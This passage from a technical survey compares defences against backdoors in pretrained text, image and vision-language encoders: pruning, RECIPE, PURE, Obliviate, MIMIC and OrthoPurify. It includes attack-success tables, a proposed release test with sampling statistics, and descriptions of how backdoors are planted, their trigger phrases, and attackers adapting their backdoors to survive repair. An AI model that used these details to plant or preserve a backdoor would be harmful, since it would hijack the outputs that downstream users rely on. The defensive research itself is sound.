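Here θᵢ is a weight in the original network and θᵢ′ is the same weight after unlearning. Lin and colleagues found that the neurons that change most when the network unlearns clean images also tend to change most when it unlearns triggered images, which the defender doesn't have. Activations on triggered images changed a lot in both cases, rising in one and falling in the other, while activations on clean images changed little.

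They then compared several scores with how much each neuron's activation actually changed when the trigger appeared. They found more of the strongly responding neurons with their own score than with average clean activation, the channel Lipschitz constant or the mask from Adversarial Neuron Pruning.

To remove the backdoor, the defender returns to the original network, takes the 15% of neurons with the highest scores, and zeroes the 70% of their weights that changed most. Zeroing selected weights reduced accuracy less than zeroing whole neurons. In a test of four attacks on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues zeroed increasing numbers of weights or neurons until the ASR first reached 0.05% or less. At that point, accuracy was 81% to 83% with selected weights and 70% to 76% with whole neurons. Many of these neurons were therefore probably also useful for clean images.

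The network then needs fine-tuning to recover its accuracy. Lin and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning on clean images with a version that adds a penalty:

L = L_CE + λ‖∇L_CE‖

L_CE is the usual classification loss, and the second term discourages large gradients. They added it because they had found larger gradients in backdoored networks than in clean ones.

| Attack | ASR with no defence (%) | ASR after zeroing (%) | ASR after ordinary fine-tuning (%) | ASR after fine-tuning with the penalty (%) |
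|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03 | 0.00 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| Blended | 99.92 | 0.00 | 6.39 | 2.61 |
| LF | 99.28 | 0.00 | 5.57 | 2.64 |
| SSBA | 97.86 | 0.00 | 7.60 | 1.66 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 91%. The fine-tuning images contained no triggers, so the rise in ASR must have come from what remained in the network.

The backdoor doesn't account for all of the rise, though. A clean ten-class network with 81% accuracy would put about 2% of other images into any given class, on average, so an ASR of exactly zero is abnormally low. The damaged network had probably almost stopped assigning triggered images to the attacker's class. At 91% accuracy the expected rate is about 1%, so the BadNets result is close to normal. The other three results are well above 1%, and with about 9,000 triggered test images, the choice of images can't explain the difference. Lin and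 colleagues report no repeated runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The learning rate made a larger difference. These are results over eight attacks, all with the penalty:

| Learning rate | Mean accuracy (%) | Mean ASR (%) | Highest ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79.43 | 6.69 | 32.87 |
| 0.01 | 91.70 | 2.18 | 5.06 |
| 0.001 | 92.50 | 7.12 | 15.19 |
| 0.0001 | 91.83 | 15.37 | 37.03 |

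A defender who chose the learning rate by clean accuracy would pick 0.001, where the mean attack success rate was more than three times its value at 0.01. Each user of a published encoder chooses the learning rate separately, and the platform can't control that choice.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives further evidence that a low ASR can hide a surviving backdoor. Repaired image networks quickly relearned the backdoor from a few triggered examples, while clean networks did not. Users' data would seldom contain such examples, so the relearning is more a sign of incomplete repair than a direct danger.

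No one seems to have tested whether backdoors return in text encoders after clean fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues used two convolutional architectures and a vision transformer, and each of their backdoors was specific to one task. Zhu and colleagues studied text encoders but measured attack success rates only after fine-tuning, so there are no earlier rates for comparison.

Measuring ASR requires a classifier, so a researcher could freeze the pruned encoder, train only a classifier on it, and compare the ASR with that of a fully fine-tuned copy. Either one could have the higher ASR, because fine-tuning on a large clean dataset can also erase a backdoor. For POR and NeuBA, the similarity between the [CLS] vector of a triggered input and the target vector would be a more direct measure.

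### A release test

A platform can't infer safety from the pruning method or the number of neurons deleted. Some 2026 attacks on transformers survive pruning by clean activity because the neurons they use are not dormant. The platform has to test the finished encoder instead:

1. Prune the suspect encoder and a clean encoder of the same design, with the same auxiliary text and the same number of deletions.
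2. Fine-tune both on several public tasks, with several random seeds and more than one common learning rate.
3. Run each classifier on the test texts without a trigger, with every known trigger, and with a few harmless rare words.
4. For every trigger and label, subtract the clean error from the triggered error.
5. Publish the encoder only if the largest difference is close to the clean encoder's and accuracy stays above a fixed minimum.

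In step 4, the triggered error is ASR(t, c), and the clean error is the same share measured on the same texts without the trigger. Subtracting the clean error from the triggered error removes mistakes the classifier would have made anyway, including the uneven mistakes that make the BadPre result hard to interpret.

Testing the clean encoder shows how pruning and an unusual word in the input affect results when there is no backdoor. Zhu and colleagues measured the accuracy of pruned clean encoders but didn't report how often the triggers changed the answers of classifiers using those encoders, so the published results lack this baseline.

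Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, argue for a similar control when measuring how much image defences reduce accuracy. They apply each defence to a "twin" network, trained with the same recipe and seed as the backdoored one but with almost no poisoned images. In their main comparison, seven of eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth destroyed it. The loss also depended on the amount of clean data. In one of their tests, fine-pruning lowered a clean network's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Both encoders should therefore get the same data as well as the same pruning.

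The control used by Xu and colleagues also changes how to read the accuracy figures of Lin and colleagues, whose defence appeared to raise mean accuracy over the eight attacks from 91.34% to 91.70%. For two of these attacks, WaNet and Input-aware, the benchmark never lowered the learning rate during training, which left the networks less accurate than they could have been. Fine-tuning then improved them whether or not they had a backdoor. Over the other six attacks, mean accuracy fell from 91.46% to 91.21%. When Xu and colleagues ran the defence on a twin, the twin's accuracy rose too. These results weaken the claim that the repair doesn't reduce accuracy, but they don't affect the finding that the backdoor partly returned.

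The minimum accuracy in step 5 prevents a ruined encoder from passing. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, one rival method lowered the mean ASR to 0.02% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, but also lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 32.2%.

Testing two encoders on three tasks, with five seeds and two learning rates, takes 60 fine-tuning runs. Each run takes an hour or less for BERT, so a platform could do this for a widely used encoder, though perhaps not for every upload.

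### Sampling error and random seeds

On SST-2, each ASR rests on about 900 sentences, half of the test set. For a measured rate p and n sentences, the 95% margin of error is approximately

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.12 and n = 900, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 900) ≈ 0.021, or about ±2 percentage points. A measured ASR of 12% is therefore compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 14%. Halving the margin would take four times as many sentences.

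Using the same sentences with and without the trigger gives a more precise comparison. Suppose the classifier wrongly assigns 108 of 900 sentences to a label with the trigger and 90 without it, and 70 sentences are in both groups. The trigger then causes 38 new errors and removes 20, so the difference is 18 ÷ 900 = 2.0 points. Its margin is

±1.96 × √(38 + 20 − 18² ÷ 900) ÷ 900 ≈ ±1.7 points

Treating the two rates as coming from unrelated sentences would give ±2.9 points and hide the effect.

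The platform should set the largest acceptable difference in advance, using the clean encoder as a guide, and require the upper end of the range to fall below it. If the limit were 3 points, this encoder would fail because the range extends to 3.7. With 3,600 sentences and the same proportions, the range would end at 2.8 and the encoder would pass. If the platform instead passed any encoder whose difference was not statistically significant, smaller test sets would make passing easier, and with a small enough set every encoder would pass.

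The maximum ASR tends to be too high because the highest measurement is likely to include upward sampling error. If six triggers each had a true ASR of 12% and their sampling errors were independent, the highest of the six measurements would average about 13.4%. The tester should therefore compare the pruned encoder's maximum with the clean encoder's maximum over the same six triggers, not with its average.

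None of these margins includes variation from the random seed, because each describes a single classifier. Testing 900 sentences on five classifiers doesn't give 4,500 independent observations. Xu and colleagues deal with this by calculating their ranges from complete repeated runs.

If a surviving trigger works in a share q of fine-tuning runs, the chance that k seeds all miss it is

(1 − q)ᵏ

If a trigger works in one run out of five, a test with five seeds will miss it 33% of the time, and a test with ten seeds 11% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss below 5% takes 14 seeds. Five seeds are enough only if the backdoor usually works.

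A full test also makes so many comparisons that some will exceed the limit by chance. SST-2, HSOL and AG News have eight labels in total, so six triggers and five seeds give 240 comparisons per encoder at one learning rate. The platform should repeat any comparison that exceeds the limit, using new seeds and fresh sentences, before it rejects the encoder or dismisses the result as noise.

### Triggers nobody has tested

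Passing the test is evidence only about the triggers that were tested. Zhu and colleagues tested five triggers on the POR encoder, while the procedure that Shen and colleagues describe plants nine. The maximum over five triggers could miss a stronger one that was not tested.

Trying random tokens helps very little. If a tester tries 300 random tokens and none activates a backdoor, the 95% upper limit on the share of tokens that act as triggers is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so this limit still allows for up to 300 triggers.

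A platform could test every token separately with about 27 million classifications for 900 sentences and one classifier, but triggers can also be phrases. Zhu and colleagues planted a POR backdoor with five ordinary phrases, including "last weekend" and "in the morning", and its maximum ASR on hate speech was 98.24% before repair. An exhaustive search is impractical even for two-token phrases, because there are about 900 million ordered pairs of tokens.

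*LMSanitator* searches for target vectors, which can recover some unknown triggers to add to the test. This search doesn't work on BadPre, which has no target vector.

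## Repairs other than deleting neurons

If a pruned encoder fails the release test, a platform can instead shrink the feed-forward weights while continuing to pretrain the encoder on clean text. On BERT with the NeuBA backdoor, this lowered the maximum ASR on SST-2 to 12.28%, compared with 65.90% after the heaviest pruning. Other repairs act on attention, small layers that a user adds, a newly trained copy of the encoder, or directions in the weights. Most of these need labelled data or the encoder's original weights, or have only been tried on image models.

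### Shrinking weights during further pretraining

Zhu and colleagues call their repair RECIPE, for "regularized continual pre-training". It trains the suspect encoder to minimise

L = Σ ‖Wᵢ‖ + L_PT

Here ‖Wᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer i, and L_PT is the ordinary pretraining loss. In BERT, the penalty applies to the first matrix (W₁) in each of the 12 feed-forward parts, and L_PT is the masked-word loss on 20,000 passages from books. All other parameters stay frozen, including attention, the token vectors, the biases and W₂. The repair therefore changes 12 × 768 × 3,072 = 28,311,552 weights, about a quarter of the model.

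The penalty's slope for a weight w in a matrix W is w ÷ ‖W‖, so the penalty pushes every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. The pretraining loss counteracts this for weights that matter for clean text, but weights that matter only for triggered text keep shrinking. The defender therefore does not have to identify which neurons carry the backdoor. If a neuron serves both clean text and the trigger, training can also keep some of its incoming weights and shrink others, whereas pruning either deletes the whole neuron or leaves it unchanged.

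The table gives clean accuracy and maximum ASR after the repair and fine-tuning:

| Encoder | Passes over the text | SST-2: accuracy / ASR (%) | HSOL: accuracy / ASR (%) | AG News: accuracy / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with POR | 4 | 90.61 / 15.18 | 95.35 / 6.17 | 90.54 / 10.91 |
| BERT with BadPre | 8 | 90.12 / 12.72 | 94.99 / 5.29 | 90.03 / 5.32 |
| BERT with NeuBA | 10 | 90.12 / 12.28 | 95.51 / 5.45 | 90.20 / 6.56 |
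| RoBERTa with NeuBA | 10 | 92.97 / 12.39 | 95.55 / 5.53 | 89.92 / 18.60 |

On SST-2, RECIPE brought NeuBA and BadPre in BERT close to the clean minimum of 9.9%. The repair was less complete on news, where RoBERTa's 18.60% is far above the 3.4% minimum for a clean four-class model of the same accuracy. For POR on news, the heaviest pruning did better than RECIPE, leaving 6.72%.

A weakness of this test is that Zhu and colleagues set the number of passes separately for each attack, as they did with the heaviest pruning. A platform could always use ten passes, but it is unknown how much accuracy a clean BERT would lose. They repaired clean BERT with the four-pass settings for POR, which lowered accuracy by 0.11 to 0.50 percentage points. Clean RoBERTa, repaired in the same way as the backdoored RoBERTa, lost 1.65 points on SST-2.

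Accuracy also can't be used to decide when to stop the repair. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the BadPre encoder saved after one, two, three, four and eight passes of the repair. Accuracy stayed stable throughout, but the maximum ASR dropped sharply only at the end of the third pass. A platform that stopped after two passes because accuracy looked normal would have published an encoder whose backdoor still worked.

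### What each part of the loss does

Zhu and colleagues removed each term of the loss in turn and also varied the weight of the penalty. These are the results for BadPre on SST-2, with the lowest maximum ASR possible for a clean model of the same accuracy:

| Repair | Clean accuracy (%) | Maximum ASR (%) | Clean minimum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54 | 99.34 | 8.5 |
| Pretraining loss only | 91.76 | 95.49 | 8.2 |
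| Penalty only | 82.59 | 19.85 | 17.4 |
| Both, penalty × 0.1 | 91.65 | 96.81 | 8.4 |
| Both, penalty × 0.5 | 91.32 | 18.26 | 8.7 |
| Both, penalty × 1 | 90.12 | 12.72 | 9.9 |
| Both, penalty × 1.2 | 89.84 | 12.61 | 10.2 |
| Both, penalty × 1.5 | 84.90 | 17.65 | 15.1 |

More pretraining on clean text barely weakened the backdoor, presumably because the text contained no triggers. Nearly all of the removal came from the penalty. Used alone, it brought the ASR to within 2.5 points of the clean minimum but ruined the encoder for ordinary use. The higher ASR at a penalty weight of 1.5 comes mostly from the classifier's ordinary mistakes, so it isn't a sign that the backdoor returned.

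The useful range of penalty weights is narrow. A weight of 0.5 left part of the backdoor in place, and a weight of 1.5 lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. A platform that has no trigger could still look for the upper end of the range by raising the weight until accuracy on a few public tasks starts to fall.

### Data, other triggers and a prepared attacker

RECIPE needs little text. With 1,000 passages instead of 20,000, the maximum ASR on SST-2 was 13.05% for NeuBA, 16.50% for BadPre and 23.32% for POR. Zhu and colleagues also tested even fewer passages against BadPre, averaging three runs. Fifty passages gave 89.16% accuracy and a maximum ASR of 14.86%, and five gave 86.22% and 22.64%. The text also doesn't have to come from the pretraining data. With 20,000 samples of web text, the maximum ASR on SST-2 was between 12.50% and 17.71% for the three attacks.

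The repair worked less well on some backdoors. When the triggers for POR were ordinary phrases, the maximum ASR on SST-2 was still 23.57% after repair, with an accuracy of 90.83%. In a vision transformer with NeuBA, the repair lowered the maximum ASR to 3.40% on CIFAR-10 but only to 67.99% on a waste-sorting task.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and adds the same weight penalty while planting POR in BERT. Repair lowered this attack's maximum ASR from 100% to 16.94% on SST-2, and to 6.01% on HSOL and 4.49% on AG News. A more determined attacker could simulate the whole repair, including fine-tuning, and train the backdoor to survive it, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

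### What RECIPE suggests about location

RECIPE's success in BERT is good evidence that the three attacks depend on the feed-forward layers, since the repair changed only those layers. POR and NeuBA probably survived pruning because some of the neurons they use are active on clean text.

The result doesn't show how many neurons are involved, because the penalty acts on all 36,864. It doesn't rule out a role for attention either, because smaller feed-forward weights change the input to every later attention layer. In RoBERTa, Zhu and colleagues also penalised some attention weights and left every parameter free to change, so that result can't separate the effect of the feed-forward weights from that of attention.

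A few extreme weights don't explain the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues clipped every parameter of the BadPre encoder to the range from −1 to 1. The maximum ASR on SST-2 was still 96.59%, although accuracy fell to 84.07%.

### Spreading attention away from the trigger

*Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhao, Xu and Yuan, 2024) describes a repair called PURE that targets the attention between [CLS] and the trigger. The defender is a user who has clean, labelled task data but does not know the trigger.

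BERT-base has 144 attention heads, 12 in each block. Each head gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In a BERT with a planted backdoor, Zhao, Xu and Yuan found that the trigger "bb" took over 90% of the attention from [CLS] in five of the last block's heads. They score a head by the variance of these weights:

Var = Σ (aⱼ − 1/n)² ÷ (n − 1)

where aⱼ is the weight on token j and n is the number of tokens. The variance is zero if all tokens get equal weight and 1/n if one token gets everything. For texts of 256 tokens, the highest possible value is about 0.0039. One head in the last block scored below 0.0005 on clean text and above 0.0035 on triggered text.

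PURE therefore treats low variance on clean text as suspicious, much as fine-pruning treats low activation. The user fine-tunes the suspect encoder, deletes the lowest-variance heads one at a time until validation accuracy falls below 85%, and then deletes the same heads from the original download. Some heads with high variance also respond to triggers, so a second step fine-tunes the pruned encoder with a penalty on concentrated attention:

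L = L_task + μ Σ λₗ ‖a‖, summed over all remaining heads

Here a is the vector of a head's attention weights from [CLS], μ sets the overall strength, and λₗ is larger for blocks whose heads have low variance. The length ‖a‖ is 1 when all the attention goes to one token and 1/√n when it is spread evenly over n tokens, or 0.2 for 25 tokens.

Zhao, Xu and Yuan tested backdoors whose only purpose is to make negative film reviews look positive. They report the label flip rate, the share of negative reviews that the classifier labels positive once the trigger is present. All the figures below are for BERT fine-tuned on SST-2:

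| Attack | Data used to plant it | Flips after plain fine-tuning (%) | Flips after PURE (%) | Accuracy, plain → PURE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, rare words | IMDB | 83.18 | 9.53 | 92.84 → 91.46 |
| BadNets, rare words | SST-2 | 100.00 | 14.63 | 91.52 → 90.46 |
| RIPPLe, rare words | SST-2 | 99.95 | 10.47 | 92.08 → 91.34 |
| LWP, rare words | IMDB | 98.27 | 14.57 | 92.29 → 90.65 |
| LWP, rare words | SST-2 | 100.00 | 71.07 | 90.00 → 88.89 |
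| HiddenKiller, sentence structure | SST-2 | 41.73 | 34.53 | 91.94 → 91.55 |
| StyleBkd, biblical style | SST-2 | 35.37 | 29.53 | 92.26 → 91.67 |

A BERT that never had a backdoor also flipped 25.47% of reviews with the unusual structure and 17.80% of those in biblical style, so the high rates in the last two rows don't by themselves show that the repair failed. Rewriting a review to fit the trigger probably changes or blurs its meaning. When Zhao, Xu and Yuan applied PURE to the clean BERT, its flip rates rose to 30.28% and 23.22%, so part of the remaining error comes from the repair.

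The penalty worked better than head pruning against most rare-word attacks. For BadNets planted with IMDB reviews, the penalty alone lowered flips to 9.72%. Pruning alone left 34.91%, with a standard deviation of 35 points over five seeds, so its result depended heavily on the seed. Pruning worked better against the LWP attack, which trains the backdoor into every layer. With IMDB data, pruning alone left 21.07% and the penalty alone left 83.55%.

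These results support the view that rare-word backdoors reach [CLS] through concentrated attention. They are weaker evidence of where the encoder recognises the trigger, because blocking the route would stop the signal wherever it began. PURE's tests didn't include POR, NeuBA or BadPre.

### Six rules for choosing heads

Chapagain and colleagues compared their gradient rule for pruning attention heads with five others, using the task-specific sentence-structure and biblical-style attacks on SST-2. The table gives label flip rates:

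| Repair | Sentence structure (%) | Biblical style (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.73 | 35.37 |
| Higher learning rate, no pruning | 33.35 | 28.22 |
| Heads with the smallest loss gradients | 31.71 | 30.29 |
| Same, with penalties that push weights to zero | 33.62 | 31.56 |
| Heads picked by reinforcement learning | 35.54 | 28.11 |
| Heads with low variance, more in later blocks | 37.35 | 33.01 |
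| Heads with the lowest uncertainty | 37.37 | 29.52 |
| Random heads, several pruned models combined | 37.54 | 32.31 |

The best rule for one attack wasn't the best for the other, and the higher learning rate nearly matched the best rule on biblical style too. Choosing heads at random reduced flips on the sentence-structure attack by about four points, compared with ten for the best rule, although combining several models may have helped the random choice. Pruning 20% of heads in the early blocks and up to 80% in the later ones gave the highest flip rate of the six rules on biblical style, so these tests don't support the idea that such backdoors sit mainly near the top of BERT.

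The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The figures for plain fine-tuning, the higher learning rate and PURE match those of Zhao, Xu and Yuan to the last digit, which suggests that Chapagain and colleagues copied them. But the older paper describes a test set of 872 sentences, and the newer paper describes one of 6,730. Part of the fall from 41.73% to 31.71% could therefore be due to the different test sentences.

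### Strengthening small added layers

To save memory, many users freeze a large encoder and train only a few small layers that they add to it. This also leaves the weights that carry the encoder's backdoor unchanged. Adapters are small networks inserted between the existing layers. LoRA adds a product of two narrow matrices to existing weight matrices, and in RoBERTa these narrow matrices make up 0.47% of the parameters.

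Kim, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Obliviate*, add two terms to the training loss for such layers:

L = L_task − λ₁ Σ ‖W_p‖ + λ₂ Σ ‖a‖

W_p is a weight matrix in an added layer, and a is again a head's attention weights from [CLS]. The minus sign rewards larger weights, whereas RECIPE penalizes them. The user can trust the added layers because they start from random values and train only on clean data. Larger weights let these layers outweigh the backdoor in the frozen layers. The last term works like the penalty in PURE.

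With adapters in RoBERTa, the maximum ASR on SST-2 fell from 100% to 2.96% for POR, 3.95% for NeuBA and 1.73% for BadPre. Accuracy fell by 0.27 to 1.32 points. The highest maximum ASR across three tasks and three kinds of added layer was 11.38%, for NeuBA with LoRA. These figures aren't comparable with RECIPE's, because they must leave out mistakes that a clean model would make anyway. A classifier with 91.10% accuracy, as in the POR test, would normally have a maximum ASR of at least 8.9%.

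Kim and colleagues tested RECIPE on a RoBERTa backdoored with POR and kept the encoder frozen afterwards. On the same scale, the maximum ASR on SST-2 was 51.85% with adapters, 39.77% with LoRA, and 11.22% with prefix-tuning, which adds trainable vectors to the encoder's layers. Zhu and colleagues always fine-tuned the whole encoder after the repair, which may have removed what was left of the backdoor. The comparison isn't exact, since Zhu and colleagues tested POR only in BERT, but a platform that uses RECIPE should also test the repaired encoder while it is frozen.

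Obliviate requires labels but no trigger. The user picks the largest λ₁ and λ₂ that lower validation accuracy by no more than two points. Kim and colleagues warn that the reward for larger weights has no upper limit, so training never converges and too much of it harms performance. They used the standard training settings for each kind of layer and found the repair effective after 10 or 20 passes.

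The Obliviate paper also tests the defense against an attacker who enlarges the encoder's weights and trains the trigger to work with evenly spread attention. Obliviate lowered the maximum attack success rate from 99.27% to 2.78% with adapters, and from 66.63% to 16.08% with LoRA.

In a direct test, Obliviate's added layers reduced the similarity between the encoder's output and the target vector to the level of a clean model. But the attacker's weights are still in the encoder, so another user who downloads it gets the same backdoor. The success of the added layers therefore doesn't show which part of the encoder carries the attack.

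### Training a new encoder to imitate the old one

A new encoder with random starting weights contains none of the attacker's neurons. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, train one to imitate the suspect encoder on clean images. Their method, MIMIC, combines three losses:

- the difference between the two encoders' final outputs
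- a standard pretraining loss that rewards similar outputs for altered copies of the same image
- the difference between maps of where each layer is most active in the image

MIMIC needs no labels, only 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the pretraining data. In ResNet-18 encoders with the BadEncoder backdoor, it reduced the mean attack success rate (ASR) over six combinations of datasets from 97.67% to 8.14%, while mean accuracy rose from 76.30% to 76.77%. Fine-pruning with the same images left an ASR of 20.99% and an accuracy of 69.64%. Against BASSL, an attack that poisons the pretraining images, the ASR was 9.84% after MIMIC and 20.48% after fine-pruning.

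Replacing every neuron was not enough to remove the backdoor. When Han and colleagues trained a new encoder from random weights on clean images, using only the first two losses, it still had an ASR of 69.04%. The old encoder's outputs on clean images must have carried enough information to pass on the response to the trigger. This single result comes from an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and tested on traffic signs, but it suggests that a backdoor can be part of how an encoder arranges its outputs, not only a property of particular neurons.

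MIMIC gives more weight to the activity maps of later layers, where Han and colleagues believe the useful knowledge lies. Their evidence is that later layers share more information with the encoder's final output. This pattern holds for any network in which each layer works only from the previous one, backdoored or not. They also found that, for triggered images, every layer shares very little information with the final output. This may simply be because the trigger makes the final outputs nearly identical, leaving little variation to predict.

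The method would require a lot of data and computation for text. Four per cent of BERT's pretraining data is about 130 million words, and the platform would have to train a new BERT from scratch. Han and colleagues tested only image encoders, with attacks that target a chosen class.

### Removing directions from the weights

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* describes OrthoPurify, which examines the change an attacker made to the weights and removes the few directions that carry the backdoor. The vision-language models answer questions about images or write captions, and consist of an image encoder, a language model and a small network that connects the two. In the main tests, the attacker fine-tunes the connecting network so that a trigger in the image makes the model output the phrase "you have been hacked lol".

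The defender must have the connecting network's original weights, W₀, as well as the suspect weights, W. For each weight matrix, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the change ΔW = W − W₀ and find the ten input directions in which it is strongest.
2. Train the original weights on 64 clean examples for eight steps, and find the ten strongest directions of that change too.
3. Match the two sets of directions as closely as possible. Any direction from the suspect weights that is more than 50° from its match counts as hijacked.
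4. Remove the hijacked directions from the change.

For one hijacked direction d of length 1, the last step is

W_new = W − ΔW d dᵀ

An input along d gives W_new d = Wd − ΔWd = W₀d, which is what the original weights would have produced. For an input x at right angles to d, dᵀx is zero, so the repair leaves the layer's output unchanged. The repair may therefore adjust every neuron in the layer slightly without deleting any.

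OrthoPurify lowered the ASR to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. Fine-pruning lowered it below 5% in eight cases but left it above 50% in twelve. Its success was hard to predict. For the same patch trigger and captioning task, fine-pruning left an ASR of 0.59% in LLaVA-1.5 and 96.88% in Qwen3-VL. In a test on LLaVA-1.5, fine-pruning used 1,000 clean samples and about 29 minutes of computing, while OrthoPurify used 64 samples and 46 seconds.

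OrthoPurify usually preserved performance on clean inputs, but not always. When it removed the VLOOD backdoor from LLaVA-1.5, the question-answering score fell from 70.18 to 61.39. Fine-pruning left the score at 64.32 and also reached an ASR of 0%.

The study includes a random control, which most of the neuron-pruning experiments lack. Removing three hijacked directions from LLaVA-1.5 stopped the patch-trigger attack completely. Removing three random directions from the same ten left a mean ASR of 70.7%, and removing the three closest to clean training left 83.79%. Across all six attacks, random removal gave mean ASRs between 36.9% and 70.7%, so the backdoors depend on particular directions. Keeping only those directions produced a low ASR, so the attacks also use the rest of the change.

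Fine-pruning seems to leave these directions largely intact. Pruned models regained a high attack success rate after as few as 50 new poisoned examples, while models repaired with OrthoPurify relearned the attack much more slowly.

In a test closer to the pretrained-encoder setting, where only the image encoder was backdoored, OrthoPurify lowered the attack success rate from 96.88% to 6.84%. A clean model had a false-alarm rate of 2.73%.

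A platform could try this on the three backdoored versions of BERT, since the original weights are public. But the attackers changed those encoders mainly to plant a backdoor, so removing the hijacked directions might yield little more than the original BERT, which users could download directly. The method would be more useful for an encoder that someone has adapted to, say, medical text. It can't repair an encoder that an attacker pretrained from scratch, because there are no clean earlier weights to compare it with.

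### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Data | Weights needed | Computing | Tested on task-agnostic text backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECIPE | 20,000 unlabelled texts, often fewer | Suspect encoder | 4 to 10 passes over the texts | Yes |
| PURE | Labelled task data | Suspect encoder | About twice the time of plain fine-tuning | No |
| Obliviate | Labelled task data | Suspect encoder | Training of small added layers | Yes |
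| MIMIC | 4% of the pretraining data, unlabelled | Suspect encoder | Training a new encoder | No |
| OrthoPurify | 64 clean examples of the task | Suspect and original weights | Under a minute for the connecting network | No |

RECIPE is the only one of the five repairs that researchers have tested on text encoders under a platform's conditions. It also takes little compute, since ten epochs over 20,000 passages process 200,000 texts, about as many as three epochs of fine-tuning on SST-2.

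A user with labelled data who freezes the encoder can use Obliviate, even if a platform has already repaired the encoder. In Kim and colleagues' tests with adapters, adding Obliviate after RECIPE lowered the maximum ASR for POR from 51.85% to 4.29%. Obliviate alone lowered it to 2.96% with higher accuracy, so such a user gains little from the platform's repair. A user who fine-tunes the whole encoder could try PURE's attention penalty, but would have to test it against target vectors first.
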